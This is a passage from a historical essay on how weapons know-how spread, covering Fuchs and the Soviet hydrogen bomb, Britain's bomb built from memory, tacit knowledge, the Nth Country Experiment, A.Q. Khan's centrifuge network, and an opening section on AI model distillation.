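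The Soviet documents, which neither Bethe nor Teller could see, support Bethe on the main point. Soviet physicists pursued the Tube for years, and it failed. Teller was right that Fuchs had handed over an important part of the answer, but the step from there to a working bomb was evidently not a slight one, because Zeldovich had Fuchs's documents for almost six years without taking it.

Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, argues that the secrecy mattered because Sakharov was better prepared than anyone to see the value of Fuchs's idea. This is uncertain, because Beria had the 1948 material sent to Tamm in March 1950, and Goncharov infers that Sakharov already knew of its ignition schemes by mid-1949. Sakharov was by then absorbed in his layered bomb and may have paid the idea little attention.

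Hirsch and Mathews suggested another source, the fallout from Mike, which contained heavy elements that could have shown a skilled laboratory that the fuel had fused under strong compression. Bethe told them that British scientists had learned this from fallout of the 1955 Soviet test, and he thought the Soviets had probably learned it from Mike. Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether the Soviets had.

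Holloway rejected the idea that fallout from Mike had helped the Soviets at a 2009 panel, according to Harvard Gazette's *How'd the Russians get the H-bomb?* (2009). Soviet documents support his view. A month after Mike, Beria told Kurchatov that the Americans had tested something related to the layered bomb, and ordered an all-out effort to finish the Soviet one. Fourteen months after Mike, Zeldovich and Sakharov were still overlooking radiation. That mistake alone does not disprove the theory, because fallout could have revealed the compression without revealing its cause. But physicists who had learned from fallout that a compressed bomb worked would probably not have been so doubtful about building one. The historian Mark Kramer suggested at the same panel that fallout from Bravo had helped. Bravo's date fits better, though the size of the explosion alone may have been enough of a clue.

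In *The Nuclear Express* (2009), the former weapon designer Thomas Reed and the physicist Danny Stillman claimed that another spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the design. Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reports that they did not name the man, who was dead, and relied partly on disagreements among Russian scientists about who deserved the credit. One of those scientists, Lev Feoktistov, had suggested that spying unconnected with Fuchs played a role. The Harvard Gazette gives the alleged spy's code name as Perseus, a name that Klehr and Haynes think the Russians invented to protect Hall.

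Holloway and Kramer found no real evidence that a spy gave the Soviets the American breakthrough of 1951. The claim also fits poorly with Soviet work on the Tube, which continued until late 1953, well after a spy could have reported the breakthrough. Wellerstein and Geist add that the Russian security services would have had every reason to reveal such a spy, because that would have taken credit from the dissident Sakharov. Even after designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were unsure whether the American ones worked the same way.

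Wellerstein and Geist conclude that information from spies had limited value and was not responsible for either Soviet bomb. They think the layered bomb was a more important source for the later design because, with some changes, it could serve as the second stage. That seems right about the designs, but the spies also influenced who worked on the problem and when. The government set up Tamm's group because of what Fuchs delivered in March 1948, and the group's task of checking a bad idea led Sakharov to a better one. Without Fuchs, Sakharov might have started later or worked on something else.

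### How the leak affected American decisions

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 started a dispute in Washington over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed it. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, urged Truman to go ahead. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on "the so-called hydrogen or superbomb" (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950).

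Fuchs had signed his confession four days earlier, though the public did not yet know. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* reports that Truman's three advisers discussed on 31 January whether Fuchs had given the Soviets a head start. Two of them, the secretaries of state and defense, then voted to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews leave open whether the case affected Truman's decision that day. The Soviet test was probably reason enough. In a separate directive the same day, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, Truman ordered a review of American strategy because of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability".

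The British announced Fuchs's confession a few days later, and newspapers reported that he might have given away hydrogen bomb secrets too. Senator Eugene Millikin said, "We will have to take an inventory to see if we have any secrets ..." according to the Press' *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950). In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out program. Hirsch and Mathews are confident that the Fuchs case influenced this second decision, and Teller later wrote that Fuchs had an important influence on the decision to build the bomb.

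Fuchs's information about the Super was nearly worthless as a design, but American officials did not know that because their own scientists had not yet found the mistakes. The leak therefore gave them a reason to hurry, regardless of how much it had helped the Soviet Union. They still feared Soviet progress after the breakthrough of 1951 replaced the Super. As acting secretary of defense, Foster argued for a larger effort in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, on the grounds that "the Russians may be as far along as we are", although Soviet scientists were still working on the Tube and the layered bomb.

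Truman's announcement in turn affected the Soviet program. Within four days the committee in charge of the program met to discuss the hydrogen bomb, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its scientists to build one. The orders of June 1948, to which Gorelik dates the Soviet crash program, required scientists only to determine whether such a bomb was possible. Some of the new urgency may have had other causes, since the successful atomic test of August 1949 had freed people for other work, and Khariton's laboratory had already ordered more theorists for the Tube in December.

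Bethe warned in 1952 that a public American effort would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". Sakharov disagreed in 1989, writing that Stalin and Beria already understood what the bomb could do and would have taken any American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov had worked on the Soviet program, and he may well have been right that Stalin would never have given up the weapon. But Stalin's government had studied the hydrogen bomb for almost two years without ordering one, and it gave the order less than four weeks after Truman's announcement.

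## Britain's copy from memory and the limits of written designs

The Soviet Union and Britain both set out to copy the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The Soviet Union had thousands of pages from the Manhattan Project, but nobody from Los Alamos joined its bomb program. Britain had scientists who had helped to build the American bomb, but they had to leave their papers behind, and American help ended before the British government formally decided to build its own. Comparing the two programs helps to show how far a written design can replace people who have worked on a bomb.

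### British scientists at Los Alamos

More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos, spread across its divisions. Peierls and Fuchs worked on theory. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluid motion, supplied much of the physical intuition that the other theorists lacked when they first studied implosion. William Penney, a mathematician, arrived in June 1944, witnessed the bombing of Nagasaki and advised the Americans at their Bikini tests in July 1946.

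How much these scientists mattered to the American project is still disputed. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, quotes the project's official history, which called the British contribution "in no sense vital". Lee finds that the British tend to overstate their part in joint efforts, while Americans understate it. The American scientists whom the congressional staff cited in 1951 were closer to the British view. For a future British bomb, it mattered more which jobs the British scientists had done, because they had not worked on every part of the weapon.

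### The McMahon Act and the British decision

American help ended in August 1946, when the McMahon Act became law and stopped the American government from sharing atomic secrets even with its wartime partners. Britain had already begun work that February on producing plutonium for bombs. In October the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said after a conversation with his American counterpart that Britain must have the bomb "whatever it costs", with a Union Jack on top of it. He did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to as he had been.

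A small cabinet committee formally decided to build a bomb on 8 January 1947, and Penney's design organization started work in June. Britain had wanted a bomb before the US passed the McMahon Act, but the act meant that it would have to build one alone.

The Americans were losing some of their own ability at the same time. According to *First Waltz*, a history of the first British bomb to enter service, when David Lilienthal took over the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, he found one usable bomb and few people left with the skill to assemble others from parts.

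### A manual written from memory

Under an agreement with the Americans, the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. Former members of the British team then wrote down what they remembered in a working manual, which they hoped would let Britain duplicate the bomb without repeating all the American research (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*, chapter written with Graham Spinardi).

Fuchs was especially helpful to the British program because he had spied for the Soviet Union. Reporting the work to Moscow had given him an outstanding memory of it, and unlike his colleagues he had taken written material out of the laboratory. He was a main source for both the Soviet and British copies of the American bomb. He worked at Harwell until his exposure in early 1950.

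The team could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but often did not know how to make the parts. They remembered some techniques for handling plutonium but knew little about its metallurgy. They had to repeat experiments whose results were still at Los Alamos. Even where they were confident of their knowledge, as with the explosives, they ran into manufacturing problems they could not fully solve. Production workers had to invent and practice new techniques for the electrical circuits.

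In November 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By early 1952 Britain's program employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

The British also gave up on an exact copy. The Americans had taken off with a fully assembled weapon on board, but the British thought this unsafe, so Penney reluctantly changed the design in September 1950. The team changed it again in mid-1951. Its members worried that small flaws in the explosives might ruin the test until trials in the summer of 1952 reassured them. Britain exploded its first bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

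Making a weapon for regular service took longer still. The Royal Air Force received its first bombs in November 1953, before they were reliable. By the end of 1955, the main contractor for the firing equipment had delivered 26 of the 120 planned units. According to *First Waltz*, a government review found that the firing equipment and a clockwork timer, rather than the radioactive parts, were holding up supply.

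### The argument about tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi explain such difficulties by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols and pass on in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put fully into words, and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, cannot explain how they do it, and they teach children by showing them and letting them practice.

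The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century. Physicists had already run into the problem in the 1930s, when they tried to build cyclotrons, an early kind of particle accelerator invented at Berkeley. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), notes that the Berkeley group published many papers on the machine, but other laboratories often could not build one without someone who had worked at Berkeley. AI researchers also take such skills with them when they change employers.

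If bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, a rival with a complete set of drawings must still learn the skill through its own practice, and there is no reason to expect this to be easier than it was for the leader. The rival's bomb may also differ from the original, because the drawings do not specify every detail. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that the Soviet and British programs were closer to reinvention than to simple copying.

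Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants, with five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics was largely known at the start, and most of the extra people worked on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated.

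MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers had very fast computers and programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs only approximated a real explosion. They considered a prediction good if the measured power of a test came within 25% of it. Deciding when to trust a program took judgment, which newcomers learned by working beside experienced designers. One interviewee thought a trained physicist needed five years to become useful, and another put the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty. A designer who had tried to write a secret textbook on weapon design gave up because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

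Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a motive to stress what documents could not convey and to argue that only testing could train a designer's judgment. But the minority who supported a ban did not deny that such judgment mattered, and neither did the computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend their programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error, while the bombs of 1949 and 1952 were larger and had more margin for error.

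### How long the copies took

The third body of evidence is how long later programs took to reach a first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi date the American program from 1942, the Soviet from 1945 and the British from 1947, which gives about three, four and five years. More precise dates show how much these figures depend on the starting point.

| Program | Start date used | First test | Time taken |
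|---|---|---|---|
| American | Roosevelt's first approval, October 1941 | July 1945 | 3 years 9 months |
| Soviet | Stalin's first directive, September 1942 | August 1949 | 6 years 11 months |
| Soviet | Crash program, August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| British | Work on plutonium production, February 1946 | October 1952 | 6 years 8 months |
| British | Cabinet committee's decision, January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |

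By every count, the two copies took longer than the original. But these times cover whole programs, and most of the work in each was making fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell from them how long the design work alone would have taken. The Soviet designers were apparently ready months before there was enough plutonium for a bomb, even though they had to check the stolen data, so the length of the Soviet program is weak evidence of how hard the design was to copy.

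Britain finished both the design and the plutonium only at the last moment, which makes its case somewhat better evidence. But Britain also had less money, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin gave his program whatever he could take from the rest of the economy.

Once each had committed itself to building a bomb, Britain took almost two years longer than the Soviet Union, even though some British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and none of the Soviet bomb's makers had. The Soviet bomb was also the closer copy, and its makers considered its differences from the American one minor. This counts against the strongest version of the thesis, that personal experience was the main thing a rival lacked. Money and urgency seem to have made more difference than having the right people.

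The British changed the design partly because they could not reproduce it, but also because they had different safety requirements and because engineers like to improve things. An assessment quoted in *First Waltz* rates the British bomb as more efficient, safer to load and easier to store than the American weapons of 1946.

The Soviet laboratory's experience still gives some support to a weaker version of the claim. When Khariton asked for 70 scientists, officials wondered why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. In 1948 the laboratory had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as Khariton's deputy because the scientists were amateurs at production.

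France apparently copied nobody, yet it took about as long to develop a bomb as Britain, which had its manual and its Los Alamos veterans. French scientists in the Manhattan Project had worked on fissile material, not on weapon design. France set up its weapons research centers in 1955 and tested a bomb in February 1960. It started later and could draw on more published science, but the similar times suggest that British experience at Los Alamos did not save many years.

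The United States founded the Livermore laboratory in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos. Livermore's first two tests failed even though it had access to American documents and fissile material, and the first left the tower that held the bomb standing. Dennis considers this an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon without tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and tried new materials. Its failures show the danger of departing from a proven design without experience, which gives a rival good reason to copy one closely. The first tests of the countries that followed the United States all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong form of their argument.

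They accept other limits to their argument. A rival can learn relevant skills from civilian nuclear power or work on conventional explosives, and it knows from the start that the task is possible. Their evidence also suggests that tacit knowledge matters less for the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb.

Later writers have made the claim more modest. Dennis argues that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a program, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He adds that some skills stop being tacit as manufacturers build them into equipment that anyone can buy. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), Ritchie treats tacit knowledge as one part of a system that also includes materials and institutions. This view fits the British and Soviet records better than the original emphasis on skill. How fast a rival learns to make a design it already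 has depends heavily on how much its government will spend.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Britain and the Soviet Union both started from an existing design. In 1964 Livermore began a secret experiment to find out whether a country needed one. The lab wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified sources. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and officials called whichever might come next the "Nth country."

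The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has collected the released documents. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began that spring. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers but could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would give away an answer. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they described the tests they wanted on paper, and weapon designers whose names they did not know calculated the results. Their final report, in December 1966, represented about three person-years of work.

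The laboratory told them whether they had succeeded only after they had briefed officials around the country. James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the report on the experiment, then said their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that this remark proved much. The government had removed most of the technical evaluation from the published report, and what remained was critical. Livermore's calculations differed from the young physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the bomb's power was unwarranted. Documents released since then strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. Frank told officials at the briefings that it had, and a State Department notice called the design workable. Nobody built the bomb to test it,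 but Frank and the reviewers could both be right, since it might have exploded powerfully without performing as its designers predicted.

Frank, who declared the experiment a success, did not think that just any three physicists could have done the same, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed with him on that point.

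The result suggests that by the mid-1960s a country could get a design without stealing one, though the earlier programs made this easier. The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. According to Nautilus, much of their information came from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for spreading civilian nuclear technology. Khariton's group had far less to read in 1945, so the experiment is poor evidence that Fuchs's documents did not help them.

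Nautilus concludes that the obstacle for a new nuclear power is fissile material, not know-how. The experiment did not test this conclusion because the physicists stopped at a paper design. Livermore's staff estimated that plutonium production facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. They assumed that the country would also have explosives plants and workshops able to make the parts, which is where the British had much of their difficulty.

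## Centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands to Pakistan and sold on

Livermore's young physicists designed a bomb on paper but had no fissile material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for centrifuges that could produce it from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium for power stations. Urenco was a commercial business, like today's AI developers, and was not competing with Pakistan. Pakistan used the designs for its own bomb, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

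A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound faster than the speed of sound. The spinning pushes the slightly heavier uranium-238 toward the wall, so the gas near the center becomes a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through a long series of them. The same kind of plant can make reactor fuel or, with more passes, material for bombs. Centrifuges use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, and a small centrifuge plant is much easier to hide.

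### Where the centrifuge came from

Countries had learned about centrifuges from one another long before Khan. According to Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009), the United States led at first but dropped the immature technology during the Manhattan Project, then learned from its spies that the Soviet Union had made important advances. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the Soviet machines after the war, left the Soviet Union in 1956. At a conference the next year, he realized how advanced his team's designs were, and he patented one in the West (Nuclear Engineering International, *Tracking the technology*). The Soviet Union led the field for a while, and Western companies gained from its work.

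An early contractor's study for the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, described in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, found that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a secret centrifuge plant, though it would need help from others with more experience to do so quickly. In the 1960s the United States pressed the Netherlands and other countries to classify their centrifuge work, partly because it feared that a foreigner might obtain the designs.

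### Khan's access

In May 1972 Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Laufer (2005), in *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, writes that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance, and returned many times with his employers' consent. *Part 1*, which summarizes a British government file on the affair, reports that he was cleared only for the lowest grade of classified material but was set to work on secret documents through a misunderstanding. A security officer later had to retire for not telling the three governments' joint commission about him, since it had to approve any outsider.

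The British file contains no sign that Khan took the job in order to steal. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late in the year he spent 16 days, unsupervised, translating documents on advanced German centrifuges. FDO also let him take classified reports home for his wife to translate. In mid-1975 he asked Frits Veerman, a photographer at the firm, to photograph centrifuge drawings at his house.

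Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied drawings and contacts at nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. The Acronym Institute thinks the list of companies may have been more important than the designs. That is plausible, because Urenco's suppliers could already make many parts that Pakistan's industry could not.

Khan had also seen newer technology than the Dutch government admitted. VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005) describes a secret official report from 1979 that a Dutch radio program obtained in January 2005. The report's main text concluded only that Khan might have seen drawings of the 4M, the most modern Dutch centrifuge, but an appendix listed his assignments on it, including translating manufacturing reports. The version parliament received in 1980 did not mention the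 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*.

### Why nobody stopped him

*Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), a Dutch Interior Ministry memo, accepts that Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 about a foreign colleague, though the ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan, by then in Pakistan, asked him for photographs of secret items. Veerman told the Dutch security service that someone at the firm had said it would be better to burn the letter. FDO dismissed him in 1978, saying it had too little work for him, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found that his reports had probably played a part.

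In October 1975 Khan asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Switzerland. FDO moved him off enrichment work, and two months later he left the Netherlands. Ruud Lubbers, then economics minister and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone in 1975 and again in 1986 because it wanted to learn more about his activities. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reported the claim, and in Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* the State Department declined to discuss "events long in the past". Laufer also mentions two American requests, but dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Lubbers was recalling events from thirty years earlier, so it is uncertain whether the CIA had any part in Khan's departure. Either way, Khan had been visiting Almelo for more than three years by the time he left.

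The Dutch were slow to grasp how much Khan had taken. He could still visit the Netherlands after he resigned. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked in Parliament why the Dutch had waited four years to inform Britain (Hansard, 1980). A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but only for two letters seeking classified information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). An appeals court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons.

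The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after American intelligence services learned of an enrichment plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American aid to the Afghan resistance. The United States sent Pakistan $600 million a year through the 1980s.

Hibbs (2008), in *Pakistan's Bomb*, doubts that a firmer policy would have ended the program. In the 1970s the United States had forced Taiwan and South Korea to stop secret nuclear work, but both depended entirely on American protection, and Pakistan did not. This is a good argument that Pakistan would not have given up, but a weaker one that nobody could have delayed it, since it relied on foreign suppliers for years.

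### From drawings to a bomb

Pakistan started buying centrifuge equipment before A.Q. Khan returned to the country. In August 1975 Shafique Ahmad Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for devices that control centrifuge motors. Exporters were tightening their rules after India's nuclear test, so Munir Ahmad Khan, the chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and A.Q. Khan's great rival, ordered his staff to stockpile everything the project needed within two years. Another Dutch firm sent more than 6,000 tubes of specially hardened steel, which were the subject of *The Khan Affair*, a 1980 cable from the US Embassy in The Hague.

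Khan's college friend Henk Slebos, whose firm had also worked for Urenco's Dutch partner, became one of his main suppliers. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) quotes Slebos as saying that he delivered "the whole lot", from electronics to construction materials. A former employer warned Urenco's Dutch partner that Slebos was taking drawings of centrifuge parts to Pakistan, but its security staff seemed unimpressed. Slebos's first conviction for illegal exports brought only a fine. Two decades later, in 2005, a court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended.

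In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory, which first enriched uranium in April 1978 (on 4 April according to Laufer, 6 April according to Khan), less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) summarizes a 2009 television interview in which Khan said that the plant had enriched uranium to weapons grade by early 1983, and that he wrote to President Zia ul-Haq in December 1984 that a weapon could be tested at a week's notice. Khan liked to take credit for the whole bomb, though Munir Khan's commission developed the first weapons. Still, Laufer also thinks that Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Pakistan did not test one until May 1998, two weeks after a series of Indian tests.

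By these dates, getting from the first enrichment to a usable weapon took almost three times as long as getting the first centrifuges to work. The stolen designs could not help with every problem. In 1981, for example, an earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges, and Khan's staff and army engineers had to redesign the beds the machines stood on.

### How much the theft saved

The Dutch government told parliament in 1980 that it could not prove Khan had deliberately taken secrets, but that Pakistan had probably saved "considerable" time in setting up a pilot plant. The government did not say how much, and it had an interest in playing down the damage.

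Pakistanis disagree about how much Khan mattered. Mansoor Ahmed argues in his 2022 history, which draws on Munir Khan's private papers, that the commission had already chosen centrifuges before Khan wrote to Bhutto and had permission for its own centrifuge laboratory by February 1975. According to a scholarly review, *Mansoor Ahmed, Pakistan’s Pathway to the Bomb*, Ahmed credits Khan's information with adding confidence and providing a list of things to buy. Munir Khan was Khan's rival, so his papers are hardly neutral evidence, but Khan's own account of rescuing a failing program is no more reliable. Still, the dates suggest that Pakistan would have tried to build centrifuges without him.

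It is harder to judge whether Pakistan would have succeeded without the Dutch designs. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, argue that Pakistan's industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without help. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that more than a dozen countries developed the technology independently, and that the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. Pakistan started during that period, but with less industry than some of Kemp's examples, such as Italy and Sweden. It would probably have succeeded eventually, but much more slowly.

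Pakistan's other route to a bomb, plutonium, gives a rough upper limit on the time the centrifuge designs saved. Munir Khan planned a plutonium reactor in 1972, but the commission began work on it only in the 1980s and finished it by 1998. If Pakistan had relied on plutonium alone, its first bomb could have come a decade later, although the government would then have had reason to build the reactor sooner. The designs therefore seem likely to have saved several years, but the evidence does not support a more exact figure.

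Information continued to flow to Pakistan after Khan left the Netherlands. He wrote from Pakistan to Urenco's staff and contractors to ask for more data, sometimes through intermediaries. Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?* (2007) summarizes reporting by Hibbs that a later Pakistani centrifuge, the P-4, resembled a model that Urenco developed between 1979 and 1983. If the P-4 was based on that model, someone was still passing designs to Pakistan years after Khan had left. The similarity alone does not prove this, since engineers working from the same earlier machines might arrive at similar designs.

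### Sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea

In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with a faster one, the P-2, and he could sell the surplus. He and his partners began using their buying network to export as well.

| Customer | Main period | What the network supplied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 to the late 1990s | Centrifuge drawings, samples and surplus parts | Iran built its own enrichment plants |
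| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | Complete centrifuges, parts for a large plant, a bomb design | Libya gave up its program in December 2003 |
| North Korea | From about 1997 | Probably old centrifuges, drawings and technical data | North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant in 2010 |

International inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003. One inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the 1970s. According to the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), he found the centrifuges identical in every detail to models he remembered. Albright and Hinderstein report instead that the inspectors recognized a Dutch design with distinctive modifications. Either way, Iran had skipped many difficult research steps by starting from machines that Pakistan no longer wanted.

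Khan's network sold Libya far more than he had taken from the Netherlands, including a promised enrichment plant with 10,000 P-2 centrifuges and a workshop for making spare parts. Companies in several countries made the parts, among them a Malaysian firm that said it believed its components were for the oil and gas industry. By the end of 2003, Libya still could not assemble one complete P-2 from these parts. Some had never arrived, but Kemp also says Libya's own institutions held it back. Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, adds that customers like Libya lacked tacit knowledge and so kept depending on Pakistan, which had engineers who could turn stolen drawings into a working plant within a few years.

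Analysts disagree about how much Pakistan's government knew. A. Q. Khan took sole responsibility in a televised confession in February 2004, received a pardon and later retracted the confession. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), David Albright thinks the centrifuge sales to North Korea had some official support, while the sales to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. The retired Pakistani brigadier Feroz Khan denies that the government approved any of them. Michael Krepon, who reviews Feroz Khan's book in Arms Control Today (*South Asia’s Distinctive Arms Race*), remains unconvinced by this denial, especially about Iran.

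American and British intelligence watched the network for years before acting. "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time," the former State Department official Robert Einhorn told the Los Angeles Times. He said officials chose to wait and learn more so they could destroy it completely. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy, which helped end both Libya's program and Khan's business. By then, Khan's network had already delivered the bomb design to Libya, in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the two services concluded he was running a smuggling ring.

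Urenco's owners had not been racing against any of these countries. The race argument is usually made about a leader and one known rival, so it leaves out countries like Libya, which could buy the technology only because Pakistan had copied it first. A leader that considers only whether its main rival will catch up may greatly underestimate how many others will end up using its work.

### The Chinese bomb design in Libya

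Governments have also passed on nuclear technology deliberately. In his foreword to Slijper's report, the physicist Zia Mian suggests that perhaps no country has built a nuclear weapon entirely by itself. His examples of outside help range from training scientists to supplying a reactor. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, also cited by the Carnegie Endowment, reserves the term "sensitive nuclear assistance" for the more dangerous kinds of help and considers low-level help with civilian reactors less of a threat.

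The Soviet Union, which had built its own first bomb from a stolen design, agreed in 1957 to help China and promised it a sample bomb. In 1959 it decided not to deliver the bomb, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. But it had already helped China with an enrichment plant, which supplied uranium for China's first test in October 1964. Ending the help may have slowed China, but Chinese engineers still had the knowledge they had gained.

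In the early 1980s China gave Pakistan the design of a warhead it had tested in 1966. According to Krepon's review, Feroz Khan's book confirms that China also supplied enriched uranium. A.Q. Khan claimed that Pakistan helped Chinese scientists with centrifuges in return, and the book seems to support this claim. If so, Urenco's technology also reached China, possibly as part of what Pakistan gave in exchange for the warhead design.

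Khan's network then sold the warhead design to Libya. In early 2004 Libyan officials handed over the papers in two plastic shopping bags, reportedly from a Pakistani clothing shop. One bag held about 100 production drawings. The other held hundreds of pages, including handwritten notes that appeared to come from a year-long course Chinese experts had given to Pakistanis. Albright and Hinderstein judge that the papers would have let Libya make most of the components with confidence that they would work, though other parts would still have been difficult. Libya said it had done nothing with the papers.

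China finished this warhead after the Soviet advisers had left, so it was not simply a copy of a Soviet or American bomb, but Soviet help had sped up the program that produced it. Neither Moscow nor Beijing had chosen Libya as a recipient, and Libya may not have been the only one. Khan's representative had offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap. Iran and North Korea both deny receiving a design. Khan's network began shredding papers and deleting emails in the summer of 2002, so investigators could not establish who else had a copy.

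## Copying AI models through their answers

Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained Urenco's centrifuge drawings while working for a Dutch firm that worked for Urenco. Power companies that bought Urenco's enriched uranium learned almost nothing about how to enrich it. AI developers also sell what their technology produces, but a rival can gain some of a model's skill by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In 2026, American companies and the US government accused six Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale. Outside researchers mostly accept that the distillation happened, but many doubt that it explains most of China's progress in AI.

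### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". The student's developer writes or collects questions, called prompts, that exercise the skill it wants the student to learn, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the teacher, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software query a model automatically. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

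A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is a prompt, yₜ is the token in position t of the teacher's answer, and θ is the student's weights. p_θ(…) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's actual next token, based on the prompt and the answer so far. Σ adds up the terms for every token of every stored answer, and the total, L, is called the loss. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. The student therefore lowers its loss by becoming more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

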